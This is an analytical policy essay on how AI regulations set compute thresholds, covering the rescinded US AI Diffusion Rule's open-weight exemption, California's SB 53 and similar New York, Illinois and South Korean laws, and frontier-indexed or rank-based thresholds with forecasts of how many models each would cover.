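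The Bureau of Industry and Security set the threshold at 10^26 operations because the weights of models trained with less compute were already stored around the world, and foreign developers also offered such models. Government experts expected the next generation of models to make threatening national security much easier. The rule also covered models trained abroad on chips subject to US export law. Kumar and Manning assumed that the United States would not regulate models trained and released only in other countries, but this provision could have applied to some of those models.

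The rule counted operations in more detail than most AI laws do. For a simple network, training takes about six operations per parameter for each training example, so a model with a trillion parameters reaches 10^26 after about 17 trillion examples. The count included fine-tuning and, in some cases, synthetic data. If more than 10 percent of the operations went into training on unpublished data from a single other model, the exporter had to add the operations used to generate that data. If the other model was closed, the exporter also had to add the operations used to train it. Developers therefore could not use distillation to get below the threshold. For example, a small model trained with 10^24 operations, mostly on the outputs of a closed model that took 2×10^26, would have counted as above 2×10^26.

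### Two versions of the exemption

The rule exempted some closed models above 10^26, but its preamble and the regulation itself describe the exemption differently. In the preamble, a closed model is exempt if the Department of Energy and the US AI Safety Institute, a government testing body, determine that it is "less powerful" than the most powerful open-weight model.

The regulation instead compares operations. It exempts a closed model trained with fewer operations than someone would need to match the most advanced published model, using the most efficient published methods. "Match" means being as capable on an aggregate of widely used benchmarks, which the regulation does not name. The threshold is then

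L = max(10^26, C)

where C is the number of operations needed to match the best open-weight model. Strictly speaking, the formula describes only the regulation's version. The preamble's version has two separate tests, one for compute and one for capability, and a model needs a license only if it meets both.

The two versions can give opposite answers. Suppose the best open-weight model scores 100 and matching it with published methods takes 3×10^26 operations.

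| Closed model | Operations | Score | Preamble | Regulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiently trained | 2×10^26 | 110 | controlled | exempt |
| Inefficiently trained | 5×10^26 | 90 | exempt | controlled |

The first case was realistic, since the Bureau of Industry and Security noted that closed developers had unpublished methods that produced more capability from the same compute. The regulation could therefore have exempted a model better than any available for download. Law firms read the exemption both ways. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* describes a compute figure that can "float upwards" with open-weight models, while Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg describe an exemption for less powerful models. The regulation's wording would probably have prevailed over the preamble's, because a preamble only explains a rule.

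The regulation also specifies that C should not fall as algorithms improve, so the threshold can only rise. Without this provision, a developer could lose its exemption even though its model had not changed. For example, if matching the best open-weight model takes 3×10^26 operations, a closed model trained with 2×10^26 is exempt. If better methods cut the requirement to 1×10^26 a year later, and no better open-weight model appeared, the same closed model would need a license.

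The threshold moved automatically in law, since a better open-weight model would change C without an amendment, but in practice exporters depended on officials to work out the new figure. A company could classify its own model only by relying on guidance from the bureau or on technical opinions from the AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy, if they had published any. Otherwise it had to ask the bureau for a decision.

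The rule's chip limits moved on a schedule instead. Approved data-center companies outside the partner countries could install computing power up to a cap in each country, and the cap rose eightfold between early 2025 and early 2027. The Bureau of Industry and Security aimed to keep these companies' clusters about twelve months behind the size needed to train the most advanced models. This limit was also frontier-indexed, but it followed a forecast, so companies knew the figures in advance. If the forecast was wrong, the gap would not be twelve months.

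### Which part applied in January 2025

When the rule came out, the Bureau of Industry and Security knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10^26 operations. Matching the best one should therefore have taken less than that, so the fixed figure set the threshold. The threshold could have been higher only if the model's developer had published its weights but kept an unusually efficient training method secret. No released closed model was known to exceed 10^26 operations until Grok-3 appeared the following month, so there was nothing yet to exempt.

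The rule similarly exempted models built on open-weight ones unless the additional training exceeded 2.5×10^25 operations or 25 percent of C, whichever was higher. (The preamble gives the first figure as 2×10^25.) Because 2.5×10^25 is a quarter of 10^26, this limit would have started to rise at the same point as the main threshold.

### Why exempt what anyone can match

The argument for the exemption is that controlling a model's weights protects nothing if an equally good model is free to download. A foreign military or terrorist group that can download the best open-weight model has no reason to steal a weaker closed one. The Bureau of Industry and Security also wanted to reduce the rule's burden on developers of closed models, who would otherwise need licenses for models that had lost their strategic value.

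This is a good argument for a rule whose only purpose is to keep weights out of the wrong hands. But it depends entirely on what is available elsewhere, so it doesn't show whether the exempted models are dangerous. Suppose an open-weight model could give a novice real help in making a biological weapon. Every closed model that was less powerful overall would be exempt, including those that could give the same help. Exempting them would do little to weaken the export control, because nobody can recall the published copies of the open-weight model.

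Duties to test models or report incidents are different because a closed model may have far more users than an open-weight one, and its developer can still add safeguards, monitor use or withdraw it. If the EU had used the same exemption in its AI Act, it would have given up those protections just as dangerous abilities became common.

The bureau judged that the benefits of open-weight models outweighed their risks "for now", and the government planned to keep monitoring them.

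### How the line would behave in 2026

According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models have lagged the closed frontier by an average of four months since January 2026, and the gap is 8 points on its Capabilities Index. Its earlier estimate was three months and 7 points. With a lag this steady, the preamble's version would work as a frontier-indexed threshold, lifting controls on closed models some months after their release while keeping the newest ones controlled.

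Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in April 2026, scored 151.6. The table compares it with 30 closed models from the preceding year in Epoch AI's data.

| Release date | Closed models | Below Kimi K2.6 |
|---|---|---|
| May to December 2025 | 17 | 14 |
| January to April 2026 | 13 | 3 |
| Total | 30 | 17 |

A capability threshold at Kimi K2.6's level would therefore exempt 57 percent of these models. The lag alone gives a similar estimate. If companies release leading models at a steady rate, a four-month lag keeps a third of a year's models under control and exempts the rest. The three models from 2026 below the threshold are GPT-5.4 mini, GPT-5.4 nano and Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus, so among the newest models it would mainly exempt the cheaper ones.

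These shares show where the capability line would fall, but a model also has to exceed 10^26 operations to need a license. Most of the 30 models have no compute estimate. Grok 4 is the only one in this data with an estimate above 10^26, and it would be exempt under the preamble's version because it scores below Kimi K2.6.

Under the regulation's version, Grok 4 would still need a license. Kimi K2.5, Moonshot's previous model, scored slightly higher than Grok 4 with about 5.8×10^24 operations, roughly a ninetieth of Grok 4's estimated compute. If Moonshot's methods are public, matching Kimi K2.5 takes no more compute than that, far below 10^26 operations. DeepSeek-V4-Pro used about a tenth of 10^26. The fixed figure would therefore probably still set the threshold in 2026, and the exemption would have exempted no models. Open-weight developers have nearly caught up in capability without catching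 up in compute, so their progress has little effect on a floor measured in operations.

The capability version has its own measurement problem. Epoch AI's confidence interval for Kimi K2.6 runs from 148.4 to 159.3, which is wider than the average gap between open and closed models, and it overlaps with Grok 4's interval. To decide whether a model needed a license, officials would often have to rely on a difference that the benchmarks cannot establish.

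An overall score can also hide a lead in one dangerous field. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page puts open-weight models' lag on cyber capabilities at six to seven months, as of October 2026. If a closed model leads both overall and in cyber ability when it comes out, an open-weight model would typically overtake it overall after four months but in cyber ability only after six or seven. For the two or three months in between, the closed model's developer could export it freely even though it was still better at cyberattacks than any open-weight model. Comparing each dangerous capability separately would fix this but require more tests and more official decisions.

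The threshold would also depend on decisions by companies outside US control. The most advanced open-weight model can come from any country, so a release by Moonshot could free American companies from a license requirement. A developer might publish weights partly to raise the threshold. If open-weight developers stopped publishing, a capability threshold would stay where it was and cover more closed models each year. It would cover no closed models if an open-weight model became the most capable model overall.

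Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November 2026. If the 8-point gap still held then, the floor would have been about 166. GPT-6 Astra, at 169, would have remained subject to export controls if its training compute exceeded 10^26 operations.

### Rescission

The exemption was never tested in practice. The Bureau of Industry and Security published *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying. Kirkland & Ellis' *BIS Rescission of the Biden Administration’s AI Diffusion Framework* (2025) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who headed the bureau, had told enforcement staff not to apply the rule. The bureau planned to publish a formal notice of rescission and a replacement rule, but Baker McKenzie noted that the bureau had not said when it would do so or what the replacement would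 contain.

The administration argued that the rule would have stifled American innovation and damaged diplomatic relations, according to Steptoe. Neither objection applies specifically to the open-weight exemption, which made the rule less restrictive.

The main federal measures of 2026, Executive Order 14409 and the White House accord, have not revived the idea of a floor tied to the best open-weight model. The director of the National Security Agency could consider open-weight models when setting the order's cyber threshold, but the order does not require it.

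## California's SB 53 and the laws that followed: 10^26 FLOP, a revenue test and scheduled review

The Commerce Department dropped its threshold of 10^26 operations along with the AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025. Four months later, California put the same figure into state law with SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. The act applies its heavier duties only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue and requires a state department to review its definitions every year. New York and Illinois have since adopted both figures. South Korea also uses 10^26 but adds a condition about the state of the art.

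### Two tiers of developer

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the act, defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. A foundation model learns from broad data and can do many tasks. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material change. A model pre-trained with 8×10^25 operations becomes a frontier model if its developer adds 3×10^25 operations of reinforcement learning.

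A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training such a model. On the most natural reading, the company must use more than 10^26 operations itself, so a company that fine-tunes someone else's frontier model with 10^24 operations is not a frontier developer. A company that adds 9×10^25 operations to another company's base model, trained with 2×10^26, is also not a frontier developer, although the EU's one-third rule would treat the result as a new model.

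Every frontier developer must publish basic facts about a new model, such as its intended uses, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. It must not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk, which the act defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

Under SB 53, a "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. It must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, summarize its risk assessments when it releases a model, and report regularly to the state on risks from using its models internally. In the framework, the company must explain how it decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities. SB 53 uses compute and revenue only to determine which companies must set capability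 thresholds, and lets those companies choose the thresholds themselves.

### The review clause

SB 53's figures stay the same until the legislature amends them. Each year, however, the California Department of Technology must recommend whether and how to update the definitions. Its first report to the legislature is due by 1 January 2027.

The clause gives the department a goal for each definition. "Frontier model" should apply to models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development", "frontier developer" to developers who are themselves at the frontier, and "large frontier developer" to those with ample resources. SB 53 thus combines fixed figures with a frontier-indexed purpose. Its clause points toward a higher compute figure more clearly than the EU's Article 51(3) does, because it does not mention algorithmic improvements. The legislature wrote in the act's findings that models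 from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, might one day pose catastrophic risks, and that this might call for additional legislation.

The department also has to consider whether a company can tell before training that a definition applies to it, how simple the definition is, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. Bommasani and colleagues proposed similar practical tests in the California Report, which the act's findings cite. No measure is best on every test. A developer knows its planned compute before training, but outsiders can repeat a capability test more easily than they can check how much compute a run used. Revenue does well on all three tests, since last year's accounts already exist and an auditor can check them, but it is a very poor guide to what a model can do.

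If a federal law or regulation defines these terms, the department must follow that definition as far as the act's purposes allow. The legislature would still decide, but a definition from Congress could influence the department's recommendation more than any technical finding.

### New York, Illinois and South Korea

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after the legislature agreed to amend it. She had objected that the bill lacked "adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), and she signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the amendments replaced the bill's figures for spending on training compute with California's revenue test.

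Illinois followed with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the law goes further than the other two by requiring large developers to hire independent auditors, starting in 2028. Both laws take effect on 1 January 2027.

| Law | Compute figure | Money test | Who can change the compute figure | Scheduled review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
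| California SB 53 | more than 10^26 | revenue above $500 million, for the heavier duties | the legislature, on advice from the Department of Technology | yearly, first report due by January 2027 |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | more than 10^26 | the same | the legislature, on advice from an office in the Department of Financial Services | yearly from January 2028 |
| Illinois SB 315 | more than 10^26 | the same | the legislature, on advice from the state's emergency management agency | yearly from January 2029 |
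| South Korea's AI Basic Act and decree | at least 10^26, plus two other conditions | none for the safety duties | the government, by amending the decree | none reported |

The New York and Illinois reviews are less focused than California's. The New York State Senate's published text calls for a yearly report with recommended updates to the law, "if any", and sets no goal for the definitions. The office can make rules to implement the act and add reporting requirements, but the rulemaking clause does not mention the definitions, so the office probably cannot change the 10^26 FLOP threshold by itself. Illinois's SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, has a similar reporting clause in its engrossed version, which was printed before final passage. A separate Illinois bill, the *AI Safety Measures Act*, would have required a state department to review the definitions, but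 it stalled in May 2026.

A state acting alone can do little to raise the effective threshold. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* notes that each law applies to any developer whose models are accessible to users in that state, which means practically every major frontier developer. For a model available in California, New York and Illinois, the lowest compute threshold determines whether any of the three laws applies. If California raised its threshold to 10^27, a model trained with 2×10^26 operations would still be a frontier model in New York and Illinois. If one state lowered its threshold to 10^25, its law would immediately apply to many more developers, whatever the other two did.

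South Korea's AI Basic Act and its enforcement decree, which took effect on 22 January 2026, add a state-of-the-art condition to the compute threshold. According to ZwillGen's *A Window Into South Korea's AI Basic Act*, the safety duties apply only to systems that meet all three of these criteria: they used at least 10^26 operations in training, represent state-of-the-art technology, and have the potential for widespread and significant effects on life, safety or fundamental rights. The International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a US government summary, gives the same three criteria. It also lists revenue thresholds, but these determine only which foreign companies need a representative in Korea.

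In the EU, a model that matches the leading models belongs to the systemic-risk class even if its training used less than 10^25 FLOP. Korea's rules cover a model only if it meets both the compute threshold and the state-of-the-art test, so older models above the threshold should drop out as technology advances.

The combination could cover very few models if applied strictly. The three models with known estimates above 10^26 (Grok-3, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4) all date from July 2025 or earlier, and newer systems outperform them. The most capable models of late 2026 have no public compute estimate, so an outsider cannot name a current model that clearly meets both conditions. Asia News Network's *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* similarly describes the rules as likely to apply to only a very limited set of advanced models.

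The science ministry will determine how the condition changes. Chambers' *Korea Releases Draft Enforcement Decree of the AI Framework Act* reports that, under the draft decree, the minister would publish further criteria by notice, reflecting the level of AI technology and the degree of risk. Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations* ranks such notices below the decree and above the non-binding guidelines. If the final rules kept this arrangement, the minister can redefine the state of the art without changing the 10^26 figure. Companies have had little reason to test these rules so far, because the ministry is generally deferring investigations and fines for at least the first year.

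### What a revenue test holds steady

A revenue test keeps the number of covered companies fairly steady even when each trains more models. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is 24 models above 10^26 FLOP at the end of 2026 and 81 two years later. If the same ten companies, each with more than $500 million in revenue, made all of these models, there would still be ten large frontier developers. Each would still need one framework and, in Illinois, one audit a year. Their compliance work would grow somewhat, though, because every new model needs its own transparency report.

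New York and Illinois will also publish a list of large frontier developers, which no compute threshold provides. These developers must file a disclosure statement with the state and share the cost of running the program.

The number of companies that meet both tests can still grow, because the compute threshold is fixed and the $500 million revenue threshold isn't adjusted for inflation. Starting from Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices, if hardware gets 1.4 times cheaper each year, a run of 10^26 FLOP would cost about $9 million in 2030. That is less than 2 percent of $500 million, so a large bank or carmaker could qualify as a "large frontier developer" with a model far behind the frontier. Bommasani and colleagues warned that tests based on company size can catch established firms that are only exploring AI. SB 53's compute threshold prevents this for now, but will become less effective as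 compute gets cheaper.

### Regulating developers or models

One reason to regulate developers rather than individual models is that guarding weights against theft, reporting incidents and making someone inside the company responsible for safety are duties for an organization, which usually carries them out for all its models at once. Much of the danger can also arise before a release, while staff use an unfinished model for research and there may be no product for a model-based rule to cover. Companies are also easier to count than models, because developers retrain, distill and rename their systems, and under a model-based rule regulators would have to decide each time whether the result is a new model.

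The revenue test also protects start-ups that may be unable to afford compliance. Writing a framework and paying for an audit is a small expense for a company with $500 million in revenue, but it could take up much of a start-up's budget. Raising the compute threshold would protect start-ups too, but it would also exempt every large company whose models fall between the old and new thresholds.

The main objection to the revenue test is that a small, well-funded laboratory could lead the field before it earns anything, because investment does not count as revenue. The affiliate rule adds the revenue of any company that controls the laboratory, but not normally that of investors with minority stakes. The test also uses revenue from the previous calendar year. A laboratory that earned nothing in 2026 and $2 billion in 2027 would stay in the lighter tier until January 2028, by which time it could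 have released several leading models.

Bommasani and colleagues advise against generic developer-level thresholds for this reason. Their example, DeepSeek, fits SB 53 poorly, because DeepSeek-V3 falls below the compute threshold and would be left out even without the revenue test. The objection applies better to a laboratory that has raised billions of dollars from investors and trained a model with well over 10^26 FLOP but has no product to sell.

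Such a laboratory would have few duties under SB 53. If it kept its best model for internal use, it would not have to publish a transparency report, which is required only at deployment. It also would not have to send the state summaries of internal risks, because only large frontier developers must do so. It would still have to report critical incidents and avoid false statements, but the civil penalties in New York and Illinois apply only to large frontier developers. A company that keeps its most capable models off the market also gives up the sales that would make it a large frontier developer.

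The original RAISE bill would have covered this laboratory because it counted spending on training compute. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that the switch to revenue narrowed the group of companies with additional obligations. A law could cover such laboratories by applying those obligations to any frontier developer with more than $500 million in revenue or more than $100 million in spending on training compute. Start-ups that only build on other companies' models would stay exempt. The spending test would lead to disputes over cloud prices, but only for companies with little revenue.

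### Three ways to update a fixed figure

A legislature can keep control of a threshold and ask for advice, let an agency amend it, or write a formula that changes it automatically. Bommasani and colleagues want thresholds that governments can update readily, and reported that many commenters on their draft agreed. They do not say in their chapter on thresholds which procedure is best.

Legislatures can sometimes act quickly. California took nearly nine months to pass SB 53, from January to September 2025, and the compute used in the largest training run would triple in that time if it grew 4.5-fold a year. But New York's amendments took only eleven weeks from introduction to signature, although the governor and legislature had already agreed on them. Korea's government was hardly faster with a change to its decree. Shin & Kim's *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026) reports that the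 ministry proposed amendments on 21 May 2026, planned for 21 July, on matters such as access to AI services for disadvantaged groups.

Most of the delay in updating thresholds comes before anyone proposes a change. The European Commission has had the power to amend its threshold for 28 months without using it, and the US Commerce Department never replaced the interim threshold in Executive Order 14110. California's department cannot change the threshold itself, but it has a deadline every year. A fixed decision date may speed up changes more than the choice of who decides.

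A formula avoids this delay but can raise the threshold when it should stay the same. If SB 53 had set the threshold at 10^26 operations for 2026 and raised it 4.5-fold every January, the 2027 threshold would be 4.5×10^26, just below the estimates for Grok-3 and Grok 4. In 2028 it would be about 2×10^27, four times the estimate for Grok 4, and the law would not apply to any known model unless a developer had disclosed a training run above that threshold by then.

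A formula with published yearly figures gives companies the most legal certainty of the three approaches, because they can look up the threshold for any future year. If the formula depends on other companies' models, a company may know the rule but not the resulting threshold. An agency can give long notice of a change, but its decision is uncertain until it announces one. Under an advisory procedure, the threshold is fixed until the legislature acts, but companies can't be sure whether it will act after each yearly report.

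Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, describe a similar trade-off for safety requirements. Specific rules give developers more certainty and are easier to enforce than broad principles, but they go out of date quickly. For now they favor principles, with close oversight and more specific rules later, partly because they assume that frontier developers can handle regulatory uncertainty. That assumption is reasonable for the companies in SB 53's upper tier, but much less so for a small company near the compute threshold, which first has to find out whether the law applies to it. SB 53's precise threshold gives small companies certainty on that question, where they need it most, while its duties remain broader.

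Reopening a statute exposes the whole law to lobbying and bargaining. New York's amendments changed the developer test and, according to Morrison Foerster, also cut the maximum fines by 90 percent, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. When an agency can change only one number, less is at stake, but interested parties know exactly where to apply pressure, as France and Germany did with the Commission. With a formula, most of the lobbying happens while the law is being drafted. After that, companies that dislike the result have to persuade the legislature to override it.

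California could get some of an agency's speed without handing over the whole decision. The legislature could let the Department of Technology set the threshold between, say, 10^26 and 10^27 operations, and require it to give a year's notice and publish its reasons. The department could then change the number but not replace the measure itself, which Bommasani and colleagues also want governments to be able to do. If the leading models turned out to need less than 10^26 operations, or the leading laboratory had no revenue, California would need a new law, and the department could only inform the legislature of the problem in its yearly report.

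## Covering models within a set distance of the largest training run

A rule can avoid the overshoot of a fixed yearly formula by following the largest training run that has actually taken place. Kumar and Manning call such a rule a frontier-connected threshold. At the start of each three-month period, the regulator looks up the largest training run so far. For the next three months, the law covers any model within one order of magnitude of that run, or above it. The line is

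L = F / 10^d

where F is the largest run at the start of the period and d is the distance in orders of magnitude. When d is 1, the line is a tenth of F.

Keeping the figure for three months reduces precision only slightly. If the largest run grows 4.5-fold a year, it grows about 1.5-fold in a quarter, so the covered band is at most 0.16 orders of magnitude wider than intended. But training often takes longer than a quarter. Epoch AI assumes about 100 days for a frontier run in 2025, so the threshold can change at least once during training. Barring corrections, the largest run on record can only stay the same or grow, so these changes can release a developer from duties but not add any. The law would still have to specify whether the threshold at the start of training or at release applies.

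The idea of a moving definition dates back at least to 2023, when Anderljung and colleagues called frontier AI a dynamic category in an appendix to *Frontier AI Regulation*. The appendix discusses several legal definitions without settling on one, and none of them measures distance from the largest training run. The closest definition would regulate only models more capable than the best model already shown to lack dangerous capabilities. That threshold also rises as AI improves, but only after someone has tested a model and found it safe enough.

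*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) proposed requiring cloud companies to identify their largest customers. The threshold would start at the compute used to train models like GPT-4 or Claude 2, and government and industry would review it regularly. In 2024 Heim and Koessler described a threshold that would adjust automatically, staying one order of magnitude below the training compute of the model that used the most. Kumar and Manning then forecast how many models such a rule would cover.

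### The forecast for 2025 to 2028

| Distance from the largest run | Median number of new models a year |
|---|---|
| Half an order of magnitude | 6–8 |
| One order of magnitude | 14–16 |
| One and a half orders of magnitude | 20–24 |

The ranges show how much the medians vary over the four years, which is very little. The forecast for any single year is much less certain. For a distance of one order of magnitude, the 90 percent interval runs from 6 to 35 models.

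The steady medians are partly a result of the method. Let T be all the compute that developers spend on training in a year, and let s be the largest run's share of it, so the largest run uses s × T. In Kumar and Manning's model, the runs within one order of magnitude of the largest use about 90 percent of the total. If their average size is a fraction a of the largest run, then

number of models ≈ 0.9 × T / (a × s × T) = 0.9 / (a × s)

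The total, T, cancels out, so the formula would give the same number of models even if developers used ten times as much compute on training, provided that the largest run kept its share and the smaller runs kept their relative sizes. Kumar and Manning assume both, because they use the same pattern of sizes and the same range for s every year.

Almost all the uncertainty therefore comes from s, which can range from 5 to 50 percent. If a is 0.32, the midpoint between 0.1 and 1 on a logarithmic scale, a median of 15 models corresponds to a share of about 19 percent.

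The observed counts are less steady than the medians. In 2020 there were 7 models within one order of magnitude of the largest run, followed by 19 in 2021, 16 in 2022 and 11 in 2023. All four counts are inside the interval of 6 to 35, but a regulator staffed for the 2020 count would have had almost three times as many models to handle a year later.

The formula explains much of this variation. GPT-3's 46 percent share in 2020 implies about six models, close to the observed seven. Minerva's 15 percent share in 2022 implies about 19, compared with 16 observed. The assumed pattern of sizes at least fits the data it came from. The forecast is less reliable about how much of the world's training compute the largest run will use, which depends on competition between a few companies.

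### How many developers can keep up

Epoch AI found no clear trend between 2010 and 2024 in how training runs were distributed relative to the largest one. This supports Kumar and Manning's choice to hold this distribution constant. But the distribution varied so much between years that using 2010's instead of 2017's could change Epoch AI's projected counts by up to a factor of two.

Unlike Kumar and Manning, Epoch AI lets the number of models near the largest run change over time, to 3, 11 or 56 in 2030 depending on the scenario. If Kumar and Manning's figure of 15 models in 2025 grew by 11 percent a year, as in Epoch AI's middle scenario, it would reach about 25 in 2030. The number of models above a fixed threshold grows much faster.

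Epoch AI calls the historical trend weak, so its conservative scenario uses the median of past years, three. This would fit a future in which only one or two developers could still pay for the largest runs. The aggressive scenario assumes that 18 percent of all notable models come near the largest run, which is closer to the rapid rise from 2019 to 2024. Epoch AI chose 18 percent mainly to agree with an earlier forecast by its own staff, so the figure of 56 provides little independent evidence.

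Under a frontier-connected threshold, the highest scenario has almost 19 times as many new models a year as the lowest. For the total number of models above 10^26 FLOP by 2030, the same scenarios differ by a factor of less than nine. Coverage under a frontier-connected threshold is therefore harder to forecast than under a fixed one in relative terms, but easier in absolute terms, because even the highest scenario has only 56 new models a year.

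Epoch AI's sensitivity analysis shows why the relative uncertainty is so large. The number of models near the largest training run strongly affects early forecasts of how many models will exceed 10^26 FLOP, but it hardly affects the forecast for 2030, because most models above that threshold will then be far behind the frontier. Under a frontier-connected threshold, it affects the 2030 forecast as much as the 2025 one.

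The years since 2023 have not settled which scenario is closest, because so few leading developers disclose their training compute.

### Covering the ten largest models instead

A rank rule removes this uncertainty by fixing the number of covered models. Epoch AI uses one in its database, which defines a frontier model as any model that was among the top ten by training compute when it was released. The label is permanent, so the list keeps growing. A law could instead cover only the ten largest models at any given time, so each new entrant would displace the smallest.

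With steady growth, a top-ten rule and a distance rule cover similar models. Suppose developers release n models a year in each order of magnitude and the largest run grows by w orders of magnitude a year. A line that is now D orders of magnitude below the largest run was at the frontier D/w years ago. By the squared term in the earlier formula for model counts, the number of models that have exceeded it since then is about

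n × D² / (2w)

This number is ten when D is 0.9, using Kumar and Manning's values of about 15 for n and 0.6 for w. The smallest model in the top ten would then have about an eighth of the largest run's compute. About 13 new models would enter the top ten each year, compared with the 14 to 16 that Kumar and Manning expect under the distance rule.

Distance and rank rules diverge when the largest training run stops growing. Under a distance rule, the threshold stops rising too, and the number of models above it grows by about 15 a year, as it would under a fixed threshold. This may already have started, since Grok 4 has been the largest known run since July 2025. Under a rank rule, the number stays at ten, but each new large model displaces another, even though neither the displaced model nor the frontier has changed.

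A rank rule also ignores the gaps between models. If only three developers could afford runs near the largest, the top ten might still include models a hundred times smaller than the leader. A rank rule makes planning harder too, because a developer must know what its rivals are about to release to tell whether its next model will be covered, whereas under a distance rule it needs only one published figure.

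### When one run moves the line

The distance rule has its own weakness, because a single training run can move the line. Suppose the law covers ten models, trained with 5, 4, 3, 2, 1.25, 1.1, 1.0, 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6×10^26 FLOP, and the line is 5×10^25. In February, a developer completes a run of 5×10^27. On 1 April, when the next quarter begins, the line rises to 5×10^26. Nine of the ten models are then no longer covered, and the largest of the ten remains covered only because it is exactly on the line.

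A leap this large is quite possible, because in December 2026 it would only return the record to its earlier trend of growing fivefold a year.

Lawmakers could soften the effect in several ways. The table shows how some of them would affect the ten models, assuming that nobody completes another large run in the following year. It leaves out the new model, which is covered in every case.

| How the law sets the line | Line on 1 April | Models still covered | Line a year later | Models still covered |
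|---|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth of the largest run | 5.0×10^26 | 1 | 5.0×10^26 | 1 |
| A tenth of the largest run a year earlier | 5.0×10^25 | 10 | 5.0×10^26 | 1 |
| A tenth of the largest run, rising at most fivefold a year | 7.5×10^25 | 8 | 3.7×10^26 | 2 |
| 40 percent of the fifth-largest run | 8.0×10^25 | 8 | 8.0×10^25 | 8 |
| The ten largest runs | 7.0×10^25 | 9 | 7.0×10^25 | 9 |

A lag gives everyone a year's notice but does not make the jump smaller. It also widens coverage in normal times. If the largest run grows 4.5-fold a year, a threshold based on last year's record is 1.65 orders of magnitude below the current record, and the law covers about 25 new models a year instead of 15. Lawmakers could compensate by reducing the set distance to 0.35 orders of magnitude. But if the largest run then stopped growing for a year, the threshold would be only 0.35 orders of magnitude below it,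 and the law would cover only about five new models a year.

If the threshold's yearly rise is capped, models drop out gradually, and companies can calculate the fastest possible rise in advance. In the table, the cap works out at about 1.5-fold a quarter. But if the threshold can rise only threefold a year while the largest run grows 4.5-fold, the covered band widens by 0.18 orders of magnitude a year. The rule then has the same problem as a fixed threshold, though the problem develops more slowly.

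Using the fifth-largest run seems the best of these options for handling a leap by one developer. In the example, the threshold rises by 60 percent, and it does not rise tenfold until five runs have reached the new scale. An average of the top five would work less well because the new run would dominate it, and the threshold would still rise more than fourfold. Using the fifth-largest run does require the regulator to have reliable figures for at least five runs. But with only one reference run, an error in a single estimate moves the threshold for everyone. That run's developer would have to report its compute, because a court is unlikely to accept a legal threshold based on an estimate as uncertain as the one for Grok 4.

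### Publishing a new figure every quarter

In the United States, a regulator could not issue a new threshold every three months through the normal rulemaking procedure. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* explains that a federal agency generally has to publish a proposed change, take comments, respond to them and then wait another 30 to 60 days before the final rule takes effect. The steps before the final rule can take several months to several years, so a quarterly figure would be out of date by the time it took effect.

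Congress could write the formula into a statute and leave the agency only to publish the size of the largest run. It could also shorten the procedure or exempt the agency from it. In either case, the statute should say explicitly that the agency may determine the figure. Since the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright*, courts no longer have to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law, so a company would have a better chance of overturning the figure if the agency's authority were only implied.

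In the 1990s, US export controls on supercomputers applied to machines above a certain number of theoretical operations per second. Ordinary commercial computers soon exceeded that number, and the Clinton administration had to raise it repeatedly. A threshold tied to the fastest computers could have made those revisions unnecessary. But the measure eventually became obsolete, and for several years the controls were ineffective at best. Similarly, a frontier-indexed threshold would keep adjusting automatically but no longer select the right models if the size of the largest training run stopped being a good guide to which models are the most advanced.

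### Whether older models become safe enough to release

Supporters see the main benefit as a workload that a regulator can plan for. If reviewing a model takes half a person-year, 15 models a year require seven or eight reviewers. Kumar and Manning's interval of 6 to 35 models would require 3 to 18, so the regulator would need some spare capacity. Under a fixed threshold of 10^25 FLOP, their median forecast is 48 new models in 2028 alone, which would require 24 reviewers, and the number would still be growing. Epoch AI concludes that a law with a compute threshold needs either a regulator that keeps growing or a threshold that moves.

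Keeping the workload manageable is a reason to limit the number of models covered, but it does not show that older models are safe to release. Kumar and Manning themselves say that the choice between a fixed and a frontier-connected threshold depends on whether the risk is absolute or relative. A model that can help a novice make a biological weapon poses an absolute risk, because it can still do so after someone trains a model ten times larger. The risk is relative if it depends on how a model compares with others, as when defenders use newer models to find and fix software flaws that an older one could exploit.

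Another argument for a relative rule is that regulators should concentrate on what they don't yet understand. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* discusses a definition under which a model would leave the frontier category once regulators were familiar with its abilities and risks. US chemicals law similarly distinguishes new substances from those on an official list. But a distance rule is a crude measure of familiarity. In the example above, a model released in March leaves the category on 1 April even if no one has studied it.

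The test that Anderljung and colleagues considered, based on models already shown to lack dangerous capabilities, fits the argument from familiarity better. It is much harder to apply, because a developer with a new algorithm or better data might produce a dangerous model with less compute than went into a harmless one. To rule this out, a regulator would need sensitive details of how both models were made.

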